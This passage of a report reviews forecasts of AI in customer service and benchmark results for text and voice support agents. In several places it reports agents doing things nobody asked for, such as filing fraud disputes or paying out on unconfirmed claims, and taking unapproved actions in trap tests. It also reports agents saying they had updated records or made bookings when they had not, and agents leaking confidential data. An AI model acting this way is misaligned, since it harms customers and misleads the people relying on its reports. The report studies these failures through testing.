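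| Forecaster | Made | Event | Due | Threshold | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Aug 2022 | AI cuts contact-centre labour costs by $80 billion | 2026 | Cost savings, short of full cost parity | Sells research to businesses |
| Gartner | Aug 2022 | AI automates one in ten interactions, wholly or partly | 2026 | Replacement, partial | Same |
| Krithivasan, TCS, in Slashdot | Apr 2024 | AI can do much of call-centre staff's work | About Apr 2025 | Task parity, partial | Sells outsourced labour and AI services |
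| Sacks, in All-In Predictions | Sept 2024 | AI replaces all first-line support | Sept 2026 to Sept 2027 | Replacement | Invests in technology companies |
| Intercom | Early 2025 | AI learns unwritten rules and builds its own connections | 2026, or 2027–28 | Task parity | Sells an AI support agent |
| Gartner | Mar 2025 | AI resolves 80% of common issues alone; costs fall 30% | 2029 | Replacement and cost | Sells research to businesses |
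| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Apr 2025 | Unreliable assistants, then a "scatterbrained employee", then some job losses | Mid-2025, early 2026, late 2026 | Below task parity, then replacement | Sell no AI products |
| Amodei, Anthropic, in Axios | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go; unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Replacement | Sells AI models |
| Altman, OpenAI, in Federal Reserve transcript | July 2025 | AI answers customer support calls | None given | Task parity and replacement | Sells AI models |
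| Gartner (2025) | Sept 2025 | No Fortune 500 company has fully eliminated human service | 2028 | Replacement | Sells research to businesses |
| Suleyman, Microsoft, in The Decoder | Feb 2026 | AI fully automates most white-collar tasks | Feb to Aug 2027 | Task parity or replacement | Sells AI office software |
| Forrester | May 2026 | 49% of current customer service jobs disappear | 2030 | Replacement | Sells research to businesses |

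*AI 2027* has done best so far, partly because its early passages were modest. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) judged the passage on personal assistants correct. As predicted, companies advertised agents for errands such as booking a trip, and the agents struggled to find users. AI Futures Project was grading its own forecast, but low usage was a specific prediction that could easily have failed.

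On measurable quantities, progress ran at about 65% of the pace in the story. At that pace, an event the story places in January 2027, 21 months after its publication, would happen about 32 months after publication, in December 2027. This is only a rough guide for office assistants, because the 65% comes from measures such as computing power, company revenue and coding ability.

The passages for 2026 also roughly match events. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that people still had to direct AI systems on complex work and catch their mistakes, which resembles managing a scatterbrained employee. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory saw no significant effect on US unemployment but weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. However, a prediction that AI would take some jobs and create others was unlikely to be wrong.

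No outcome has been published for Gartner's $80 billion forecast, but it was probably too high. At the US median wage, $80 billion would pay about two million full-time representatives, while the best-known single cut, at Salesforce in 2025, removed 4,000 support staff. Gartner's forecast that one in ten interactions would be automated was probably right if taking a caller's name counts, since a survey cited by All-In Predictions found some form of AI in 98% of contact centres in 2025. That forecast is less certain if the AI has to finish the case, because another analysis on the same page found that only about 11% of large US firms had deployed AI agents at scale in customer service.

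Krithivasan's prediction was partly right, though perhaps too early. Ravindran and colleagues report that voice AI increasingly handles routine calls in India, such as password resets and order updates, while people still handle calls that involve several problems or mix languages. They also describe companies that brought human agents back after service got worse, which contradicts Altman's statement that the bots made no mistakes.

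The two-year mark in Sacks's forecast passed in September 2026 without the predicted replacement, and the three-year mark is still to come. Leggett said in the summer of 2026 that plenty of entry-level support work remained. The same evidence counts against Intercom's faster timeline of 18 months, which ended around the middle of 2026. Intercom's slower timeline, in which companies still need many human agents, has matched 2026 better so far.

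The period covered by Amodei's forecast began in May 2026 and has almost four years left. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, far below 10%. McCrory does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027, so two senior people at the same company have made opposing forecasts.

### What counts as "handled"?

Gartner's 80% forecast will be difficult to score even in 2029, because the announcement does not define a "common" issue. Gartner's *Customer Service Leaders Should Strategically Integrate Agentic AI to Enhance Efficiency* (2025) mentions automating "routine, low-risk tasks", which comes closest to a definition. But a lost bank card is a common, routine issue that is not low-risk, because the caller may be a thief. A company could also choose not to count an issue as common because its AI handles it badly.

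If "common" means the 60% to 80% of cases that consumer support teams consider routine, the forecast implies that AI will resolve 48% to 64% of all cases. Under a narrower definition, 80% of common cases might be a quarter of all cases.

The word "handled" can also mean different things. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company and its AI greets all of them. It passes 300 to human agents. Of the other 700, 100 give up and 50 come back the next day with the same problem. The company could truthfully report that AI was involved in 100% of cases, contained 70%, or resolved 55% for good. The wording varies in the same way in the early results that Forrester cited. According to destinationCRM's *AI Agents to Automate Half of Customer Service Jobs by 2030*, AI is "involved in" 96% of enquiries at Anthropic and "handles" 90% of those from travellers at Heathrow Airport.

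Sacks predicted that AI would replace all first-line support. To score the forecast, All-In Predictions restated it as AI replacing essentially all of the jobs, so that it handles the majority of first-line enquiries. If AI handled 60% of those enquiries in September 2027, Sacks's original forecast would be wrong, but it could count as correct under the restatement's majority criterion.

Amodei said AI *could* eliminate half of entry-level jobs, so his forecast would not be wrong even if no jobs were lost. It is easy to check whether unemployment reaches the range he gave, but a recession could also push it there. Suleyman's "fully automated" could mean either that AI is able to do the tasks or that companies actually use it to do them.

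These problems are common in AI forecasting. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that too few forecasts in the field have known outcomes to show which forecasters are reliable. They also traced some disagreements to the same confusion between feasibility and adoption.

### Do insiders know better?

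People at AI companies can test models before the public sees them. At the Federal Reserve conference, Altman described using an unreleased model to program home lights and music in five minutes, a job that would once have taken days. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected this head start to grow, because a company that uses its best models for its own research has less reason to release them. Software vendors have different inside knowledge, such as the millions of real customer questions on which Intercom based its four types of query. Few AI researchers have seen those questions.

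One earlier insider forecast has a respectable record. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted human-level general AI by 2027. In mid-2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as still open or too early to grade.

But Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that AI companies often release a model only a few months after seeing its first results. That head start helps with a forecast for next year, such as Suleyman's, but much less with one for 2030. The companies also can't learn from an unreleased model whether an insurer has written down its refund rules or will accept liability for mistakes, and both Intercom and Forrester identify obstacles of this kind.

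Some of these forecasters have an obvious commercial interest. Intercom ends its timeline by recommending its own product, and warns managers that they are already late if they have no AI agent. Amodei's warning is harder to interpret. Axios noted that it came after he spent a day on stage promoting Anthropic's products, and a prediction that AI will do the work of half the junior staff is also a sales pitch to their employers. But the warning also invites regulation, and Amodei suggested taxing AI companies perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. He tells critics who suspect hype to ask what happens if the warnings are right, which is a good reason to prepare but not evidence for a particular date.

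Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. Insiders' forecasts therefore deserve the most weight on what models will be able to do within a year or so. People who run banks or accounts departments may know more than people who build the models about how quickly staffing there will change.

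## How well do AI agents handle written customer-service cases in tests?

In written tests of customer service, the best AI agents now complete between 80% and 99% of simulated airline, retail and telecom cases. In mid-2024, a leading model completed about 35% of the airline cases and 61% of the retail ones. The best agents complete only about half of simulated banking cases that require searching hundreds of company documents. These results don't establish that AI agents match humans on these tasks, because the tests have no scores from trained support staff for comparison.

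### How τ-bench works

Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, released the τ-bench ("tau-bench") test in June 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that works for an invented shop or airline. The agent has a written company policy and tools that read or change a database of customers and orders. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 test cases, and the airline has 300 flights, 2,000 bookings and 50 cases.

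In one retail case, the customer, Mei Davis, is in debt, sad and very terse. Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save.

The agent has to find the order, read the policy and look up the prices of the cheaper versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent cannot do both. Returning the bottle saves $54.04, compared with $41.64 for the exchange. The agent should give Davis both figures, get a clear yes and record the return.

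When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct final state. The agent passes only if it returned the bottle, refunded the right credit card and changed nothing else, and if its messages contained both "54.04" and "41.64". This grading is fast and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment, but it works only if each case has one right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the customers' instructions until they found no ambiguity. They ran each retail case more than 40 times with an older model and checked every case that the model rarely or never passed.

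Under this grading system, changing the wrong record hurts an agent's chance of success far more than looking up the wrong one. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that each additional wrong change cut the odds of success by up to 92% in the airline cases and 96% in the retail cases. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an 85% chance of success to about 31%. The difference is partly due to the grading, but a wrong refund would also be harder for a real company to undo than an unnecessary search.

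### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The usual score is pass@1, the share of cases that an agent completes on a single attempt. Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the chance that the agent completes the same case on all of *k* separate attempts. If researchers run a case *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimate is

pass^k = average over all cases of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. For example, an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has 15 all-successful groups of four out of 70, so its pass^4 on that case is 21%.

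An agent that completes 85% of cases on one attempt may still be unreliable over repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 85% chance of success, the agent would succeed four times in a row 52% of the time (0.85⁴) and eight times in a row 27% of the time (0.85⁸).

The true figures are higher because cases differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent always completes half of the cases and completes each of the others 70% of the time. Its pass@1 is still 85%, but its pass^4 is 62% and its pass^8 is 53%. If it instead always completes 85 cases out of 100 and always fails the other 15, pass^k stays at 85% for any number of attempts. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail cases and had a pass^8 of about 25%, compared with the 2% (0.61⁸) expected if all cases were equally difficult.

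A company mostly sees different customers with different problems, so pass@1 is the better guide to how many cases an agent will get right. But pass^k helps show whether the failures are predictable. The company can learn which cases to send to human agents if the AI agent always fails the same 15%, but it won't know which cases to check if the failures are random.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Scores have risen steeply since the launch. Sierra's *τ-bench* repository adds results from late 2024, and *TAU-bench Airline* reports Princeton University's own tests of models from 2025. For 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* and *Tau2 Telecom* collect published scores, and AI Router's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* covers more recent models. *τ²-Bench*, a 2025 extension by Barres, Dong and colleagues, added the telecom cases.

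| Cases | Date | Leading model | pass@1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | June 2024 | GPT-4o | about 61% | Yao and colleagues |
| Retail | Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | LLM Stats |
| Airline | June 2024 | GPT-4o | about 35% | Yao and colleagues |
| Airline | Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | Sierra |
| Airline | 2025 | o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | *TAU-bench Airline* |
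| Airline | Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | AI Router |
| Telecom | June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | Barres and colleagues |
| Telecom | Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | LLM Stats |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Sierra and others corrected many of the cases over time. Agents have also been inconsistent across repeated attempts. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 46% of the airline cases on one attempt, but only 22.5% on all four attempts.

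The airline scores have also bunched together. AI Router's top nine models come from five developers, yet their scores range only from 78.1% to 80.2%, a gap of about one case in 50. The scores are probably this close because the models fail many of the same cases. Those cases may be hard, or their answer keys may still be wrong.

### When the customer has to act

In the retail and airline cases, the customer only has to talk. In technical support, the customer often holds the broken device. For example, a customer in the telecom cases of Barres and colleagues might report that mobile data has stopped working. The agent can switch on roaming for the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. A model plays the customer and uses a simulated phone with 30 functions when the agent asks it to. The agent has to work out what is wrong by asking the customer to look at the status bar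 or try a setting. A program then checks whether the phone works.

For comparison, Barres and colleagues also let the agent operate the phone directly. Agents succeeded less often when they had to guide the customer instead, by 18 to 25 percentage points depending on the model. They could often work out the repair but could not get the customer to carry it out.

Within a year this difficulty had almost disappeared from the test, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 99.3% and GPT-5.4 scoring 98.9%. But the cases combine faults from only 15 groups, and the agent has a policy outlining how to diagnose them. A near-perfect score shows that AI can talk a cooperative customer through a known procedure, but it is weaker evidence about faults that have no written procedure.

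### Banking cases that require searching documents

τ-Knowledge, the test with the simulated bank, removes some of that help, because the agent has to search the bank's documents for the procedures and for some of its tools. At the launch in March 2026, the best model that Shi and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the 97 cases. No model had a pass^4 above 13.4%.

Shi and colleagues varied how the agents got their information, to separate finding the rules from applying them. With no documents, models completed about 2% of cases, mainly because two of the cases check that the agent does not invent an answer when the bank has none. With all 698 documents pasted into the instructions, the best score was only about 12%. With exactly the right documents for each case, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 39.7%. It had scored 24.7% when it searched for documents itself, so better searching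 could have gained it about 15 points, but it would still have failed about 60% of cases.

In the most common type of failure that Shi and colleagues describe, about 23% of the total, the agent searched badly or made assumptions when it should have asked. For example, when a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards. Another 14.5% of failures involved products that affect one another, such as a savings account whose advertised bonus was worth less than the higher basic rate on a different account.

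Some less common errors would worry a bank more. In about 5% of failures, the agent did things in the wrong order. One customer asked to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is open, so the agent needed to raise the limit first, but many agents followed the order of the customer's requests. In about 4% of failures, the agent accepted something it should have checked. In one case, a customer said a dispute had been approved, and many agents paid out the money even though the system had already shown that it was still under review.

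Scores have since doubled, with Shi and colleagues reporting in a May 2026 update that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of cases on one attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. It searched about 9 times per case, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2, but its searches were more precise and it searched again when the customer raised something new. Weaker models often searched once at the start and relied on whatever they found. Many also took the correct action and then added one nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer had asked only for a replacement card.

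By early December 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max had the best score, 51.3%, according to the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* results page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%, so less than one case separated the three. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so its scores may differ slightly from Sierra's for reasons unrelated to the models. Even so, the newest models now do clearly better when searching for documents themselves than the March models did when given the right ones. The models must therefore have improved at applying the rules as well as at finding them.

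### Tests in business software

Other developers have built tests around the customer-records software that support staff also use. *CRMArena-Pro*, by Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce, puts agents in a working copy of Salesforce's system filled with invented customers. It covers 19 kinds of task in customer service and sales. In May 2025, leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the first request contained everything they needed, but only about 35% when they had to ask follow-up questions.

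Huang and colleagues also had users ask for confidential information, such as another customer's email address or order details. The agents almost never treated it as confidential. Instructing them to protect it helped, but often made them worse at their ordinary tasks. Any bank or insurer would consider an agent that fails to protect this information unusable, but a test that counts only completed tasks would miss the failure.

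AI agents score much higher on newer tests of this kind. Salesforce reports in *Salesforce Koa* (2026) that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each completed 91% of 97 tasks involving conversations with simulated customers. Claude Opus 5 completed 82.7% of the 555 tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026). GPT-5.6 Luna completed 80.7% at a normalized cost of $4.77 for the whole test, compared with $191 for Claude Opus 5, so a small gain in accuracy can be very expensive. Both tests use different tasks from *CRMArena-Pro*, so the rise from 35% to 91% does not measure progress.

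Independent results are lower. Artificial Analysis runs a test by the software company ServiceNow that covers eight kinds of office work, including customer service, human resources and email. In one task, the agent prepares for an audit by creating a folder with four documents, giving two auditors temporary access and marking two technical incidents as resolved. An agent that marks the incidents as *closed* fails the whole task. The leading model in July, Claude Fable 5, passed 79% of the individual checks but completed only 51% of the tasks, according to *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026).

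Claude Fable 5 still led the *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* in early December with 51.1%, although Artificial Analysis had by then tested newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Progress on this test has therefore been much slower than on the banking cases. The overall ranking is also a poor guide to support work. In July, for example, GPT-5.5 ranked first in customer service but 20th of 28 on tasks in Microsoft's workplace chat program, Teams.

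### Guessing when a fact is missing

An agent that lacks a fact can say so, look it up or make something up. Artificial Analysis uses a separate test called AA-Omniscience, made up of factual questions from several fields, to measure how often models guess. It reports how many of the questions a model failed to answer correctly were answered wrongly rather than declined.

Artificial Analysis put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, and a rate of 4% means it gives one or two.

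An AI support agent can normally consult company documents, so these rates do not predict how often it will make up a refund rule. But those documents have gaps, and the difference between 59% and 4% is large enough that a company might reasonably prefer a model that completes slightly fewer cases but replies "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

### Are simulated customers realistic?

A language model that plays a customer tends to be polite, patient and well organized. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people, who played the customers in all 165 retail and airline cases. The simulators gave too much information at once, were too cooperative and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. The pass or fail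 grade also had little to do with how the participants rated the service, so these scores cannot show whether agents meet the telephone-banking milestone's condition about not annoying customers.

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found a smaller overall gap between results with simulated and human customers. They chose 18 retail cases, ranging from those GPT-4o never completed with a simulated customer to those it always completed, so that its average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants as the customers, the rate was 45.2%.

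This average combines larger differences in opposite directions. On the cases that GPT-4o had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of that rise would occur by chance, because an agent can fail five times in a row on a case it sometimes completes. On the cases it had completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Each group contained only three cases, so neither figure is precise.

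Results also depended on who the customer was. GPT-4o completed 50.6% of cases for white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points. An AI agent that matches employees on average could still fall short for a particular group, though human agents may also serve some customers worse than others.

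Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse. Barres and colleagues found a 40% error rate in the retail simulator, including 12% critical errors, such as contradictory instructions, which can make a case impossible even for a perfect agent. The problem is much smaller in the banking test, where Shi and colleagues found critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations. Researchers are working on more lifelike simulators. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), for example, checks simulators against 483 of the conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected. For now, the retail and airline scores are probably somewhat too high as estimates of success with ordinary customers, and a lead of a few points is too small to safely support a claim of task parity.

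### Faulty cases and leaked answers

According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline cases had known faults. In some, the answer key required the agent to cancel a flight against policy, so an agent that followed the rules failed. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others. The software vendor Future AGI counts more than 75 corrections.

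These faults made the early scores too low, so the rise since 2024 overstates how much the models improved. With the faults corrected, AI is closer to parity than the old scores implied. In *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only the 26 sound cases, the best agent completed 83.1%. With so few cases, the margin of error could be as much as 14 points either way.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect and inflate scores. Princeton's researchers tested one version of the agent that was given a few worked examples. They later discovered that the examples included actual test cases, and in December 2025 they removed all of that version's results. The remaining scores come from a version without the examples. But the retail and airline cases have been public since June 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o partly because it came out before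 the test did. The banking cases have been public for a much shorter time, and Artificial Analysis keeps some of the ServiceNow tasks private.

### Actions the customer did not approve

If the agent had returned Mei Davis's water bottle without asking for confirmation, it would have broken the shop's policy and still passed the test, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Employers would count such a return as a mistake, so the scores overstate how often the agent does the whole job properly.

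Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tried to measure such behaviour in personal assistants, which do errands for one user instead of serving a company's customers. The researchers set traps, such as a request to "see what Dana thinks" of a draft email that the user had not agreed to send. Three recent models given only basic instructions avoided unapproved actions and other violations in 59% to 75% of the trap runs.

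Olieslagers and colleagues work for Wajo, a company whose own assistant scored 94%. Many of the violations were debatable, but when the researchers read through the flagged runs, they found clear harm in 9% to 19% of all trap runs. Those runs were designed to tempt the models, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. It would still matter in a bank, where an unapproved action can move money.

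### The missing human score

The largest gap is that Yao, Barres, Shi and their colleagues do not report how often human agents complete the same cases. Zhou and colleagues refer to a "human baseline", but they mean human *customers* talking to an AI agent. The best AI agents complete about 80% of the airline cases, so they have already passed task parity on them if trained staff would complete 75%, but are well short of it if staff would complete 95%.

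A score of 51% would be poor if bank staff completed 90% of these cases, and good if they completed half. Either figure is possible. Employees forget rules, misread account records and skip steps, and the banking cases are harder than most calls because they draw on so many documents. Before the launch, two reviewers worked through every banking case by hand and confirmed that a person with the right documents could solve it. A perfect score is therefore possible, but the review didn't measure how a first-line employee would score while searching for the documents with a customer waiting.

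Sierra or a bank could settle this by giving first-line staff the same cases, documents and simulated customers. At 20 minutes a case, one employee would need about 32 hours to work through all 97.

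## How close are AI agents to passing for human staff?

In short text chats, AI can already pass for a person. In a 2025 experiment, people who chatted with a human and an AI at the same time picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. By phone, the best voice agent completes about 80% of simulated support calls, compared with 30% for a leading model from August 2025. No published experiment seems to have tested whether callers can tell such an agent from an employee. European Union law now generally requires that callers be told they are talking to an AI.

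### What a phone agent has to do

Unlike a text agent, a phone agent first has to work out what the caller said. The standard telephone encoding samples sound only 8,000 times a second, so it cannot carry anything above 4,000 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies. People guess the missing sounds from context, but context doesn't help much with a surname or an email address. Background sound makes recognition harder still. In one comparison in Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, speech recognisers got about four times as many words wrong over noise as over music. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) cites call-centre research in which recognition failures led to more complaints and more demand for human service.

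The agent also has to decide when to speak. The simplest rule is to treat a caller's turn as over after a fixed silence, say 0.7 seconds. But a caller reading out a card number may pause for longer than that after eight digits, and the agent would interrupt. If it waited two seconds instead, it would leave two seconds of silence after every "yes". A better system also uses what the caller has said so far, so it would keep waiting after eight digits because the card number is incomplete.

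Callers also make sounds while the agent is talking. If a caller says "No, the other card," the agent should stop and respond. If the caller says "mm-hmm," a backchannel that shows they are following, the agent should carry on. It should also ignore a cough, or a "hold on" meant for a child in the room.

Live conversation works best when the reply starts within half a second, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, but looking up an account and checking a refund rule can take much longer. Human agents cover the delay by saying something like "let me just check that", and voice agents have started to do the same. *OpenAI launches three new voice models for developers* (Tarre, 2026) describes such phrases in OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.

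### Chains and speech-to-speech models

Many voice agents chain three programs together. A speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. This was still the dominant design in May 2026, according to Newcomer's *Customer Support & Dictation Loom Large*. A company can put any text model in the middle and check the text at each stage. But each step can add delay and make interruptions harder to handle, as ilsoftware.it's *OpenAI lancia le API per le conversazioni vocali con GPT-Live-1* explains. A plain transcript also omits tone of voice, so a hesitant "yes" looks the same as a firm one.

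Speech-to-speech models take in and produce sound directly. The newest are "full-duplex", meaning they can listen while they talk. OpenAI's GPT-Live decides several times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*. The model hands difficult requests to a stronger text model while it keeps the conversation going. OpenAI made this design available to other companies, with support for telephone lines, in September 2026 (OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

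This division of labour addresses a weakness of earlier voice models, which had to answer within a second and so had little time to reason.

### The τ-Voice test

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 of Sierra's written support cases into phone calls (114 from retail, 50 from the airline and 114 from telecom). A language model writes the caller's lines, and a speech synthesiser speaks them. The company policies, the tools and the correct final state of the database stayed the same, so a voice agent's score can be compared directly with a text agent's.

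Each agent took the calls under two conditions, both with telephone-quality sound. In the *clean* condition, callers have American accents and don't tend to interrupt, and there is no background noise. In the *realistic* condition, callers have a range of accents, phone from noisy places, cough, interrupt, say "mm-hmm" and talk to other people in the room, and about 2% of the audio drops out.

GPT-5 completed 85% of the cases in text. The best voice agent completed 51% with clean audio and 38% with realistic audio. Ray and colleagues also added the difficulties one at a time in the retail cases to find out which mattered most.

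| Voice agent | All cases, clean | All cases, realistic | Retail, clean | Retail, noise added | Retail, accents added | Retail, interruptions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 48% | 46% | 30% | 52% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 71% | 67% | 60% | 57% |
| Google | 31% | 26% | 45% | 40% | 44% | 33% |

Most of the gap between voice and text existed even with clean audio, partly because GPT-5 can reason silently before it replies. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not, completed 54% of tasks, only slightly more than the best voice agent with clean audio.

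Accents lowered scores more than noise did on average, but the effect varied widely by company. With accented callers, xAI's agent lost 18 points and Google's lost only one. The accents were synthetic, so the results are a rough guide to how people with those accents would fare. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since xAI's agent apparently did better when callers interrupted it.

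Two raters reviewed 91 failed calls and blamed the simulated caller for only 14 of them. The most common obstacle was the identity check. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and then could do nothing else on the account. An agent that hears each character correctly 99% of the time will get a 20-character email address entirely right only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). In the lost-card case, such an agent could fail before it had to decide which card to freeze.

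But among the tasks that text models completed and most voice agents failed even with clean audio, logic errors were slightly more common than transcription errors. Some agents failed to act on the second half of a request. In one call, the agent told the customer it had updated a shipping address, but it had not called any tool.

Agents also had trouble with timing on calls. In one example, a customer calls to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. Eight seconds in, Google's agent interrupts the customer's first sentence with "Hello!" Later, the agent is silent for five seconds after the customer answers a question. When the customer says "Give me a moment" to somebody else, the agent stops mid-sentence to reply, "Sure, take your time." However, it correctly keeps talking through an "mm-hmm".

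Each company's agent had this problem in a different form. OpenAI's responded to every turn and interrupted least often, on 14% of turns, but it correctly ignored only 6% of the coughs, "mm-hmms" and remarks to other people. xAI's ignored 57% of them but cut in before the caller had finished on 84% of turns. An employee who responded to most coughs or interrupted on most turns would sound very odd.

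### How fast voice scores have risen

Sierra's *τ-voice*, a later post on the same test, reports that the best score rose from 30% for OpenAI's August 2025 model to 67% for an xAI model from April 2026. The post does not label the audio condition, but these are almost certainly realistic-audio scores. The last increase, from 38% to 67%, took about two months, and 38% was the best realistic-audio score in the paper. Sierra attributes the increase to the reasoning xAI had added to its voice model.

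Scores have kept rising, though the newer figures come from a different tester. By mid-November 2026, Phonic 1 had scored 79.9% on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra doing the reasoning, scored 74.5%, and Grok Voice 3.0 scored 71.6%. Riley (2026), in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index*, says the test calls have heavy accents and background noise, so they are closest to Sierra's realistic condition.

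Joining the two series into one line would be a mistake, because Artificial Analysis gives 52.1% to the xAI model that Sierra puts at 67%. Artificial Analysis uses its own set of synthetic voices, but it is unclear whether this explains the 15-point gap. Both put OpenAI's August 2025 model at about 30%. In Artificial Analysis' results, scores rose about 50 points in 15 months, from that model to Phonic 1.

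Text agents have also improved. Their best scores in retail, airline and telecom now average roughly 93%, weighted by number of cases, although no single agent achieved all three and Sierra has corrected some of the cases. By this rough comparison, the gap between voice and text has shrunk from 47 points in the March paper to about 13.

Other tests give lower results. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on calls about banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and deliveries, plus a set in which the agent guides a pedestrian through a city. The callers have already tried self-service and failed, and the agent may not transfer them. The best system, the same xAI model, completed 49% of the tasks. Its score can therefore be 67%, 52% or 49%, depending on who runs the test and what the calls are about. One system's score within *DUPLEXWORLD* ranged from 20%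 to 67% depending only on the subject. The study did not include the models released in the autumn.

Calls with several speakers are harder for agents, such as when a couple is on speakerphone but only one of them has the account. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests groups of two to seven simulated people who share one voice agent, each with their own requests and permissions. The best system satisfied everyone without breaching anyone's privacy in 65% of the sessions that involved tools, and agents did worse with larger groups.

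Artificial Analysis has since added tests of the weak points, described in its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. One moves the simulated bank to the telephone. In another, the agent calls a customer to collect a single item, such as an email address or the name of a medicine, and passes only if it records the item exactly in ordinary audio, over a bad line and with heavily distorted speech. For a bank, the second test may be more informative than an overall completion rate, because every call involving an account starts with a similar step.

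### Good conversation and good service

All these callers are simulated, but *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test with paid human participants. Each participant carried out the same errand with two voice agents and chose the one they preferred. The errands included booking a dental check-up and ordering two pizzas for under $45.

In August, the agent that people liked best, a fast version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed 74.6% of the errands that required an action. The most successful agent, from xAI, completed 94.7%. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 completed 89.8%, yet the published ratings imply that people would have chosen the Google agent over it about two times in three. Artificial Analysis found that in some conversations the agent sounded as though it had made a booking when it hadn't, and participants couldn't discover this later because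 they had no real appointment to attend.

People tended to prefer agents that answered quickly, but speed is of little use if the agent can't do the job. In the November results, one model started speaking after 0.44 seconds but completed only 17.5% of the simulated support calls. Another came first on spoken reasoning questions but took almost nine seconds to start answering. Phonic 1 completed the most support calls and took 0.61 seconds to start speaking, so the trade-off between speed and competence is weaker than it was.

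The test also gives some support to the older design. A chain built around GPT-4o Mini, a small language model from 2024, completed 90.5% of the errands, more than most of the speech-to-speech models. A company may therefore not need the newest kind of voice model to book appointments, although the errands were simple and a chain might do worse on a call with more interruptions.

Bhosale and colleagues point out that an agent that never does anything would score almost perfectly on ignoring distractions and fairly well on turn-taking. Conversation scores therefore mean little unless the same agent also gets the work done.

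### Can people tell?

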